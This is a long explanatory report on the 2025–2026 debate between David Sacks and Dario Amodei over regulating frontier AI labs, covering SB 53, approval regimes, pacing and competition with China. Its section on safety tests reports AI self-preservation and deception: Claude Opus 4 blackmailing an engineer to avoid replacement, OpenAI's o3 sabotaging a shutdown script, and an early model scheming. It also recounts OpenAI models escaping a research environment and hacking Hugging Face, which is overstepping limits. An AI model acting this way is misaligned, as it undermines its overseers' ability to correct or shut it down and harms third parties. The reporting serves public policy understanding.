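# David Sacks and Dario Amodei on whether frontier AI labs need regulation to pace themselves, 2025–2026

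## Who Sacks and Amodei are, and what they disagree about

David Sacks is an American technology investor who has advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence since January 2025. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Since 2025 the two have argued in public over how far government should regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The argument narrowed in September 2026, when Amodei called on those companies to slow down and wrote that some of the slowdown would need government support. Sacks replied that they could slow down whenever they liked and needed nothing from the federal government.

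### The two men

Sacks grew up in Tennessee after his family left Cape Town. He has an economics degree from Stanford and a law degree from the University of Chicago. He was chief operating officer of PayPal, then founded the workplace messaging company Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, where he has made some of his arguments against Anthropic.

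In December 2024, President-elect Trump picked Sacks to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, and to fill a new post as White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency (McKenzie, 2024). Sacks did the czar's job as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 working days a year, and split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House held that only the days he spent on the czar's work counted.

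He gave up the czar's post on 26 March 2026. Reuters described him as joining the advisory council at that point, but according to Zeitzer (2026), in *White House Announces New Members of President's Council on Science and Technology*, a presidential order of January 2025 had already made him its co-chair, alongside Michael Kratsios. The council lacked members until the White House named the first 13, the day before Sacks stepped down. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, noted that almost all of them were current or former chief executives of large technology companies. The council makes recommendations and has no power to make rules. Sacks has therefore written about pacing only as an adviser, though Axios, in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), judged that he kept his influence when he dropped the title.

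Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would be the fastest route to new treatments, as Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By 2016 he was also working on the technology's risks. In 2021 he and a group of colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic. He reasoned that a company that built AI carefully and still succeeded commercially would lead its competitors to adopt the same habits, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic has done well commercially. In August 2026 Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025. Amodei is therefore asking for limits on an industry in which his own firm is a leader, as Sacks has repeatedly pointed out.

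### Labs, promises and rules

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The American labs mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The boundary of the category shifts over time, and where a law sets it matters a good deal. A law can set it by counting FLOPs, the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and covering every model above a fixed number. Sacks objects to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs. By his figures in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the leading models take roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. He argues that a law with the lower number would reach companies far smaller than Anthropic.

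A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no court or agency can enforce as a safety rule. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation or lose customers or staff, but it faces no penalty. Trump called the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

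A binding rule is a requirement in law, with penalties for breaking it. It can be more or less demanding:

- Under a transparency rule, a developer must publish its safety policies and test results, but it still decides for itself whether and when to release a model. California's SB 53, which the state adopted in 2025, is a law of this type. Anthropic was the only major lab to back it, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.
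- Product liability makes a company pay for harm that a defective product causes. Courts step in only after someone has suffered the harm, though the prospect of a lawsuit may make the company careful beforehand.
- In an approval regime, government must permit a model, or can block it, before training or release. Anthropic proposed a version of this in June 2026. As Axios described it, the government would have standing authority to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

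Sacks calls this last kind of regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The label suits an approval regime but not SB 53, which doesn't make companies wait for approval, and much of the heat in this dispute comes from using the word "regulation" for both. Amodei made the same complaint in an August 2026 post that Kahn quotes, writing that whether regulation entrenches big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

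Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. It was central to the 2025 argument because Congress had passed no general AI safety law while states, especially California, were writing their own. The 2025 moratorium was a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It would not have paused AI development. The White House still wants preemption. The summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists overriding state laws among the framework's aims, along with a preference for creating no new regulatory body.

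Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI models become more capable, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) brought the word into the dispute with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that training and technical progress would continue, but that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

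### Chronology, June 2025 to December 2026

- 5 June 2025: Amodei, in a *New York Times* op-ed, opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and asked for a federal transparency rule instead.
- 9 August 2025: Sacks posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong", pointing to five American companies in vigorous competition at the frontier, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).
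- 14 October 2025: Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", words that Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, and a week later Amodei published a rebuttal.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", about 20,000 words on AI's dangers and his remedies, which Kahn (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*.
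- 26 March 2026: Sacks stepped down as AI and crypto czar and stayed on as co-chair of the advisory council.
- June 2026: Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic released with it a plan for binding audits of frontier models, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.
- 17 July 2026: Sacks, reacting to a strong new Chinese model called Kimi K3, warned that having federal agencies approve models before release was a way to lose the AI race.
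- 12 September 2026: Sacks answered *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei had just published, by telling the labs to go ahead and slow down on their own.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact.
- 17 October 2026: Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).
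- 30 November 2026: Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation in a second essay on pacing, and Sacks objected the same day to the 10²⁵ threshold.

### What changed after 2025

The 2025 exchange was about transparency laws, state laws and motives, not pacing. Amodei was not asking anybody to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and supported SB 53. Sacks held that a "patchwork" of state rules would stifle American companies in a race with China, and that Anthropic was after regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firm asking for them, for instance by burdening its rivals. He made that charge in October 2025, eleven months before Amodei's September 2026 essay, though people now quote it as if it were a reply to the essay.

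On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) summarised it as a request that Washington create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. Amodei borrowed the phrase in September and linked to the petition. He and Sacks began arguing over whether the labs can slow themselves down only after that.

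Some of what Amodei has asked for since 2025 follows from his earlier position. He still wants a federal law that spares small companies, and he wrote in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers while giving smaller competitors an advantage. The June 2026 plan goes further because it includes a power to block releases, not just a duty to publish test results. His support in September for slowing down was a change of mind, which he dates to "the last few months". He says the calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong.

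Sacks has changed his position less than Amodei has. He objected to the federal approval regime that Anthropic now wanted on much the same grounds as he had to state laws, citing approval queues, regulatory capture and competition with China. His reply of 12 September is harder to reconcile with that position. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes him telling the labs that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He was probably calling the labs' bluff rather than recommending a slowdown. In July he had warned that China was close to catching up, and an American agreement to slow down would presumably help it do so. Two days after the reply, he told an interviewer for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

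The October post seems to mark a small but real change in Sacks's position. A year earlier, he had attributed Anthropic's policy work to fear-mongering. Now he allowed that parts of a bill Anthropic had written might be reasonable for the largest developers, but complained that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His objection was about which companies the rules should cover, as was his 30 November response to Amodei.

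### Several questions in one

Sacks and Amodei disagree about more than one question, and a person could consistently side with Amodei on one and Sacks on another. Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating it as a single disagreement.

Part of the disagreement is over whether frontier AI is dangerous enough that its developers should slow down. Amodei thinks it is, for two reasons. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which he believes has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. The other is an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Sacks thinks such fears are overblown. In September he replied to the labs that if they believed their own warnings, they could act on them, which would be a fair point even if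 the warnings were correct.

Slowing down unaided can mean one company slowing alone while its rivals carry on, or all of them slowing together without government help. Sacks meant the second when he told the labs to agree among themselves. Amodei divides the problem into three parts. Anthropic could decide by itself to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with the access of an employee, and it promised to do so. Common limits on the pace of progress need the other companies, and some ways of agreeing on them are, he writes, "legally challenging, and will require government support". The last part is coordination with authoritarian governments. So the two men agree that a lab can do something by itself, but they disagree about the shared limits. Sacks says the labs need no antitrust exemption to agree on them, and accuses those who ask for one of wanting to "form a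 cartel".

Even if the labs cannot pace themselves on their own, it does not follow that government should approve models before release. A transparency rule might be enough, or the threat of lawsuits, which Sacks says already disciplines the companies. Amodei's November principles combine risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Each of these needs its own justification, because evidence that AI is dangerous does not show which of them would work.

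The dispute is also about who should decide. Sacks wrote in August that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize". A slower pace would not resolve this worry about who holds power, but it would not necessarily make it worse. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on 13 September that safety was the companies' responsibility, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. By contrast, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse and wants regulation to change the incentives, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. The charge of regulatory capture mostly concerns this question of who decides. If Anthropic stands to profit from a rule,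 that is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing it, but the rule may still be necessary.

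## Amodei's 2025 case for binding transparency rules

In June 2025 the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* explained that Senate Republicans had by then made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband funds, because Senate rules keep non-budgetary matters out of such bills. Amodei argued against the moratorium in a *New York Times* guest essay on 5 June and called for a federal transparency rule instead.

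### The argument of the June essay

Amodei began by pointing out that the leading labs Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published their risk management policies and gave independent researchers access to their most advanced systems. He noted that no federal law required them to do either, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

Edwards (2025), in *In 10 years, all bets are off*, reported his further argument that companies might not keep this up, because their incentives could change as their models became more powerful. Three months later, when it endorsed California's SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that without such a law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Thorough testing takes staff and time, and a candid report can embarrass the company that publishes it. A lab that tests thoroughly and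 reports candidly while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, which presumably grows as the commercial stakes rise. If the law puts the same duty on every lab, none gains an advantage by disclosing less.

Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to make a voluntary practice mandatory. Developers would have to post on their own websites how they test models, how they reduce risk and how they decide whether to release a model. Voters and legislators could then follow what the models could do and judge whether to regulate further.

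Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He predicted that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so he thought ten years was much too long to stop states from acting. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025) reproduced a passage in which he said that, without a federal plan, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy. He thought Congress should pass a standard, and that until then states could adopt narrow disclosure rules that would give way to it.

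This part of the argument is fairly robust because it depends only on ten years being a long time in AI, which few people on any side would deny, and not on the two-year forecast being right. Amodei overstated it a little if he meant that nothing would apply to AI companies, since the provision covered laws that single out AI and would seemingly have spared general ones, such as those against fraud.

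There was less evidence for the prediction that labs would become less open. The one example was Google, which launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the safety report that normally comes with a new model. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. One late report doesn't establish a trend, and nobody outside Google knows whether commercial pressure caused the delay, but a leading lab had delayed its disclosure without penalty.

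Amodei's own account of the industry weakened the case for binding rules. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, he said that other companies had published safety policies within a few months of Anthropic's, and that Anthropic's commitments had "held up pretty well". This was the Race to the Top working as he hoped. He could still consistently argue for binding rules, because a written policy is easy to keep when models are weak and may be much harder to keep when it stands in the way of a profitable release, although in June 2025 that later difficulty was a forecast.

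### What the tests he cited showed

The essay opened with safety tests, which Amodei compared to wind-tunnel trials of aircraft. One came from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the testing report published with the model two weeks earlier. The testers set the model up as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In 84% of runs it threatened to expose the affair, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values.

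The testers designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly tended to choose ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic found no sign of coherent hidden goals in its wider testing. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived", and Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that nobody has to ask an AI system before switching it off. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic said that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude no longer did so after Anthropic made changes.

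Amodei's second example was OpenAI's o3, which had interfered with its own shutdown. Palisade Research, an outside group, had given several models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the machine would shut down when they asked for the next problem. The instructions told the models to allow the shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reported that o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs.

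His third was that Google's Gemini was getting close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks. This accurately reflected Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Google defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and it sets alarm thresholds well below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alarm threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. In response, Google planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

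These results support the claim that testing finds things the public would want to know. The best example is Gemini. When Google launched the model in March, outsiders couldn't read about the cyber alarm because the company had not yet published the model card. The results didn't show that the models of mid-2025 were about to do serious harm, and, as Edwards noted, Amodei didn't present them as imminent threats.

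The Claude system card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against deploying it because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic attributed this largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and worked on that problem. It had no results from Apollo for the final model, but judged from similar tests of its own that the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market. Anthropic chose to publish all this, and a transparency rule would require other labs to publish at least a summary of such findings.

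### Anthropic's proposal of July 2025

A month after the essay, on 7 July, Anthropic turned the idea into a model law that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. The plan in Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had five main duties for the companies it covered:

- Write a "Secure Development Framework" that explains how the company will assess and reduce unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm and harm from models acting on their own against their developers' intentions.
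- Publish the framework, minus sensitive details, and certify that the company is following it.
- Publish a system card when releasing a model, and update it after any substantial revision.
- Tell the truth about compliance. A lab that lied about following its framework would break the law, and existing whistleblower protections would then cover an employee who reported the lie.
- Meet minimum standards for disclosure that would start out light and change as the field agreed on better practice.

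Anthropic wanted the law to cover only the largest developers. It suggested identifying them by a combination of measures, such as computing power, test performance, revenue and research spending. Its example thresholds were annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It invited startups to comment on the figures.

The company argued against going further. It wrote that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so "rigid government-imposed standards" would be especially harmful. It described its plan as an interim step while industry, governments and academics worked out proper safety standards, and as a way to gather evidence on whether more regulation was necessary. It also argued that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they were making voluntarily at the time.

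### What SB 53 requires

California acted before Congress. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and convened a panel of experts to advise on a replacement. Wiener based SB 53 on the panel's findings. Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about the 2024 bill because its precise tests would quickly have become obsolete. SB 53 relied on disclosure instead. AINews reported that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 for its restraint. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, California enacted it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

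*California SB 53* (2025) classifies companies by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That revenue threshold is five times the example Anthropic suggested in July.

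The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The duties differ by size:

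| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts: release date, intended uses, restrictions, a way to contact the company | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
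| Models in internal use | None | Confidential risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
| Truthfulness | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The same for statements about following the framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No extra duty |
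| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and no contracts that gag them | An anonymous internal channel for reports |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek |

Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, slightly overstated SB 53's exemption when he wrote that it covers any company with revenue below $500 million, so that the law applies only to the very largest. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute line of 10²⁶ operations must still publish the basic report, tell the truth about catastrophic risk, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It is exempt from the safety framework, the published risk assessments and the civil penalty, though its employees can still sue it for retaliation.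 Probably few companies are in this position, since training at that scale is expensive, and Amodei was right about the great majority of startups, which train nothing near that size. But a well-funded new lab with little revenue could easily train such a model without having to tell the public how dangerous it was.

Legislators had softened the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, made the assessments of internally used models confidential, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as one of these incidents only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 would probably not be reportable unless someone was hurt, the damage was catastrophic,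 or the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

The penalty is small too. In October 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 75 minutes. Fines could add up across many violations, but the law must rely mostly on publicity and on a company's reluctance to be caught breaking it.

When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it worried that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. It also asked for more detail about tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. The final law requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but does not let the department change them.

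### National rules, chips and who decides

Amodei published his October statement during a public quarrel with the White House, and used part of it to answer the charge that Anthropic wanted to harm startups. On policy, he repeated his June position. He preferred a uniform federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had supported SB 53 because "we can't wait for Congress to act". He had opposed the moratorium, which the Senate had since voted down, because it offered no federal alternative. Anthropic had taken the same position in July in its response to the White House's AI Action Plan. It shared the administration's concern about inconsistent state laws but opposed blocking the states if the federal government did nothing.

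SB 53 is compatible with this preference for a single national rule because it gives way wherever federal law overrides it. Congress passed no such law in 2025, and Anthropic kept backing state laws. In his June 2026 essay, as quoted in a Fudan University commentary, Amodei credited the company with helping to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He could fairly say that he backed state laws while arguing for a national one because Congress had left him no other route, though a company operating in all three states might still object.

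In the October statement, Amodei also replied to people who feared that state rules would hand the lead in AI to China. He wrote that the real danger to American leadership was selling China advanced chips that it could not make. In July, Anthropic had objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip there, arguing that the chip's memory bandwidth made it valuable for running advanced models and that no Chinese chip matched it. Amodei added that Anthropic refused to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies and gave up revenue as a result. These positions suggest that he cared about the race with China, but they don't settle whether SB 53 would slow American labs down, which depends on how much it costs them to comply.

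In November Amodei gave a broader reason for regulation, telling Anderson Cooper on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

His answer was disarming, but the laws he supported would not have changed the situation much. Under SB 53, Amodei and Altman still decide what to build, how much risk is acceptable and when to release a model, though outsiders learn more about those decisions and have a better chance to object. If the problem is that nobody elected the people in charge, publishing their reasoning only partly solves it.

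In 2025 Amodei asked for nothing stronger than transparency rules. He did not call for slower development, and Anthropic wrote in July that regulation should not impede innovation or delay AI's benefits. He did not ask for a licence to train large models or for government approval before a release, and he disliked SB 1047 partly because it prescribed tests.

### Whether the law changes anything

By Amodei's own account, SB 53 made little difference to how Anthropic worked. He told KQED that testing for catastrophic risks and being open about it was "something that Anthropic actually already does". In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office also described the bill as a way to codify voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made. A law requiring what companies already do would seem to add little except paperwork.

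Amodei's argument can answer the objection that labs already publish safety policies, because it concerns what they would do later. A legal requirement changes little for a lab that already complies, but it still binds that lab when it is under pressure to move faster. It also covers less careful companies. California's legislators found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 also went beyond publishing policies, notably by setting deadlines for reporting incidents and requiring regular summaries on models in internal use. Large business and technology groups opposed the bill, which suggests that it required something new of some companies, though the groups may have feared the precedent more than the duties.

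The reply still has a gap, because developers write their own frameworks. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But it can lower its standards at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had warned that competition would tempt labs to cut back both their safety work and their disclosure. SB 53 deals with disclosure, so a lab can still lawfully take more risk to keep up with a rival if it does so openly. Embarrassment will deter some companies, but probably least when competition is most intense.

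The record since then doesn't show how much SB 53 added. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, noted in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that every member had published a framework. The law had been in force for a month by then, but the main developers were already publishing frameworks before it passed.

Critics who wanted stricter rules thought Amodei's proposal could do harm. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) agreed with him that disclosure was urgent. But they feared that a federal law requiring only disclosure and barring states from asking for more would make the industry's existing conduct look responsible and block bills that might change it. They recalled that technology companies facing calls to ban police use of facial recognition had endorsed regulation, and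 that Washington state then passed a weak law with Microsoft's support. They also noted that fifteen months after Altman told Congress regulation was essential, OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision in SB 1047. The OpenAI example also supports Amodei's case for binding rules, since it shows that a lab's support for oversight can fade quickly.

The same trade appealed more to opponents of state regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of technology, argued that Amodei had understated what the states were planning, which included audits, liability and in some cases criminal penalties. A federal law confined to transparency looked attractive by comparison. Mittelsteadt thought that 50 separate transparency laws would be a burden and might even make models harder to understand, but he called a national one "absolutely the way to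 go". Amodei's critics were therefore more supportive of the June essay's central proposal than the tone of the argument suggested. It was less clear whether disclosure would be enough, and by June 2026 Amodei himself was asking for government to have the authority to block dangerous models.

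## Sacks's 2025 case against new AI regulation

Sacks thought SB 53 was tolerable on its own. In early October 2025, days after California enacted it, he told his *All-In* co-hosts that if the states wanted only reports on safety risks, it would be "a bunch of red tape and it wouldn't be so bad", according to the transcript in Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. He objected to the dozens of additional reporting laws he expected to follow, with different deadlines, and to the harsher laws he expected in California itself.

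In speeches, posts and interviews during 2025, Sacks argued more broadly that regulation would do harm, because America was in a close race with China and a patchwork of state laws would burden small companies most. He also saw little need for it because, in his view, forecasts of a sudden leap to superintelligence had failed and power was already spread among several competing labs and open models that anyone could run.

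### The race with China

Sacks argued that the US was in a close AI race with China in his first public remarks as an official, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington in June 2025. He estimated that China was "maybe" three to six months behind, Alper reported for Reuters. According to CIO Dive, he said that people a year earlier had believed the "fallacy" that America's lead was so big that "we could pretty much do whatever we wanted". The White House later explained that his estimate referred to AI models, and put Chinese chips one to two years behind American ones, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

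Sacks said Trump had told him in his first week that the United States had to win the AI race, and that only China had the talent, power generation and chips to compete. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* quoted his warning that the "repercussions would be significant" if America lost. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that he accepted a role for "constructive regulation" but complained that Washington's instinct was to restrict and control. By January 2026 he was less accommodating and equated calls for more safety infrastructure with abandoning the race, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

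Delay matters more in a close race, but a rule affects the race only if it causes delay. To argue against SB 53 from a lead of three to six months, Sacks needed some estimate of how much the law would delay a lab. On the podcast, he instead argued from the number of state laws. Amodei had said that Anthropic already did what SB 53 asked, so the law would presumably delay his company very little. Sacks's premise is a stronger argument against an approval regime, where a slow agency could use up a lead of a few months, but Amodei wasn't asking for such a regime in 2025.

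China also regulates AI. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece that shares Sacks's view of state laws, conceded that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". It objected that Chinese companies face the same rules nationwide, while American companies face rules that vary by state. If that is the handicap, a single federal law, even a fairly demanding one, would remove it.

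Sacks's critics doubted that he applied the premise consistently. The administration had allowed chip sales to China, which Amodei considered a bigger threat than state laws. In October, Sacks defended the administration against people who wanted a tougher line, and said he considered himself "a China hawk" (Bloomberg, *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance*, 2025). Neither man compared how much the chips would speed China up with how much the laws would slow America down, which would be necessary to settle which was the greater danger.

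### Fifty sets of rules

On the podcast Sacks said that all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than a thousand altogether, and had passed 118 laws. A startup would have to find out what each state required it to report, to whom and by when. He thought this might be worse than Europe, because the EU had at least tried to create one authority. MeriTalk quoted him as saying, "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one." He credited America's success with the internet in the 1990s to its single national market. A startup that won at home was close to winning worldwide, while a European rival still had to learn the rules of some 30 countries.

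Thierer made a similar argument to Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He said that small innovators struggle most with compliance, and quoted scholars who said "paperwork favors the powerful" because only companies with resources get through it. This is plausible, since a reporting duty that takes a lawyer a month to meet is trivial for Google but a serious expense for a company of five people.

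Sacks also feared that modest laws would lead to intrusive ones. He called SB 53 "the camel's nose under the tent" and said that Wiener and his allies had 17 more AI bills waiting. As an example of where this would lead, he pointed to a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covers decisions that have a disparate impact on groups defined by characteristics such as race, age or sex. He described a mortgage officer who uses AI to assess applicants on credit ratings and savings, with no mention of race. If the decisions still disadvantaged one group more than others, he said, Colorado could prosecute both the lender and the model's developer, even if the model's answer had been truthful. He saw no way for developers to comply except by building in a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) that changed the answers.

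His totals make the burden on AI developers look heavier than it was. Most bills never become law, and most AI laws don't tell anyone how to develop a model. That September, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that only a few states were debating rules for developers, and that those rules mostly concerned transparency. Colorado's law was the exception, and the state's leaders were considering changes before it took effect. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies, so if every state copied it, the laws would inconvenience OpenAI and Google but leave nearly all startups unaffected.

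Sacks had a better case against laws on the use of AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, but *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* points out that companies and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands of AI systems a year, probably millions, on top of existing models. The Colorado law applied to businesses that merely used AI, many of them small. Conflicting laws like that could do the damage he described, but he grouped them with laws like SB 53, which hardly affect small firms.

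Sacks also complained that California's market is so big that its rules become everyone's. He compared AI to cars, saying that manufacturers had to follow California's emissions standards nationwide because they couldn't build a different car for each state. A co-host replied that manufacturers had built different versions, and that the standards had cleared the smog over Los Angeles. The argument also partly conflicts with his complaint about fifty state regimes, because if companies follow California's reporting rules everywhere, they have one set of rules, though not one that Sacks would have chosen.

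### The August 2025 argument against "doomer" forecasts

On 9 August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks posted his fullest argument that AI was less dangerous than people feared. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted and endorsed it. According to Sacks, the "Doomer narratives" depended on a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). In these narratives, the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence.

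Sacks thought the evidence contradicted the theory that a single all-knowing model would emerge. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking each other with new versions, which "shouldn't be possible" if one of them had taken off. Models were also becoming more specialised, with different strengths in coding, mathematics and personality.

Sacks called this situation "Goldilocks". Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and he expected this to produce a "balance of power", in the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan's phrase, between many combinations of people and AI. He most feared "a marriage of corporate and state power", in which government used companies' safety teams to censor people. He thought that would be harder to arrange with several strong companies than with a single dominant one.

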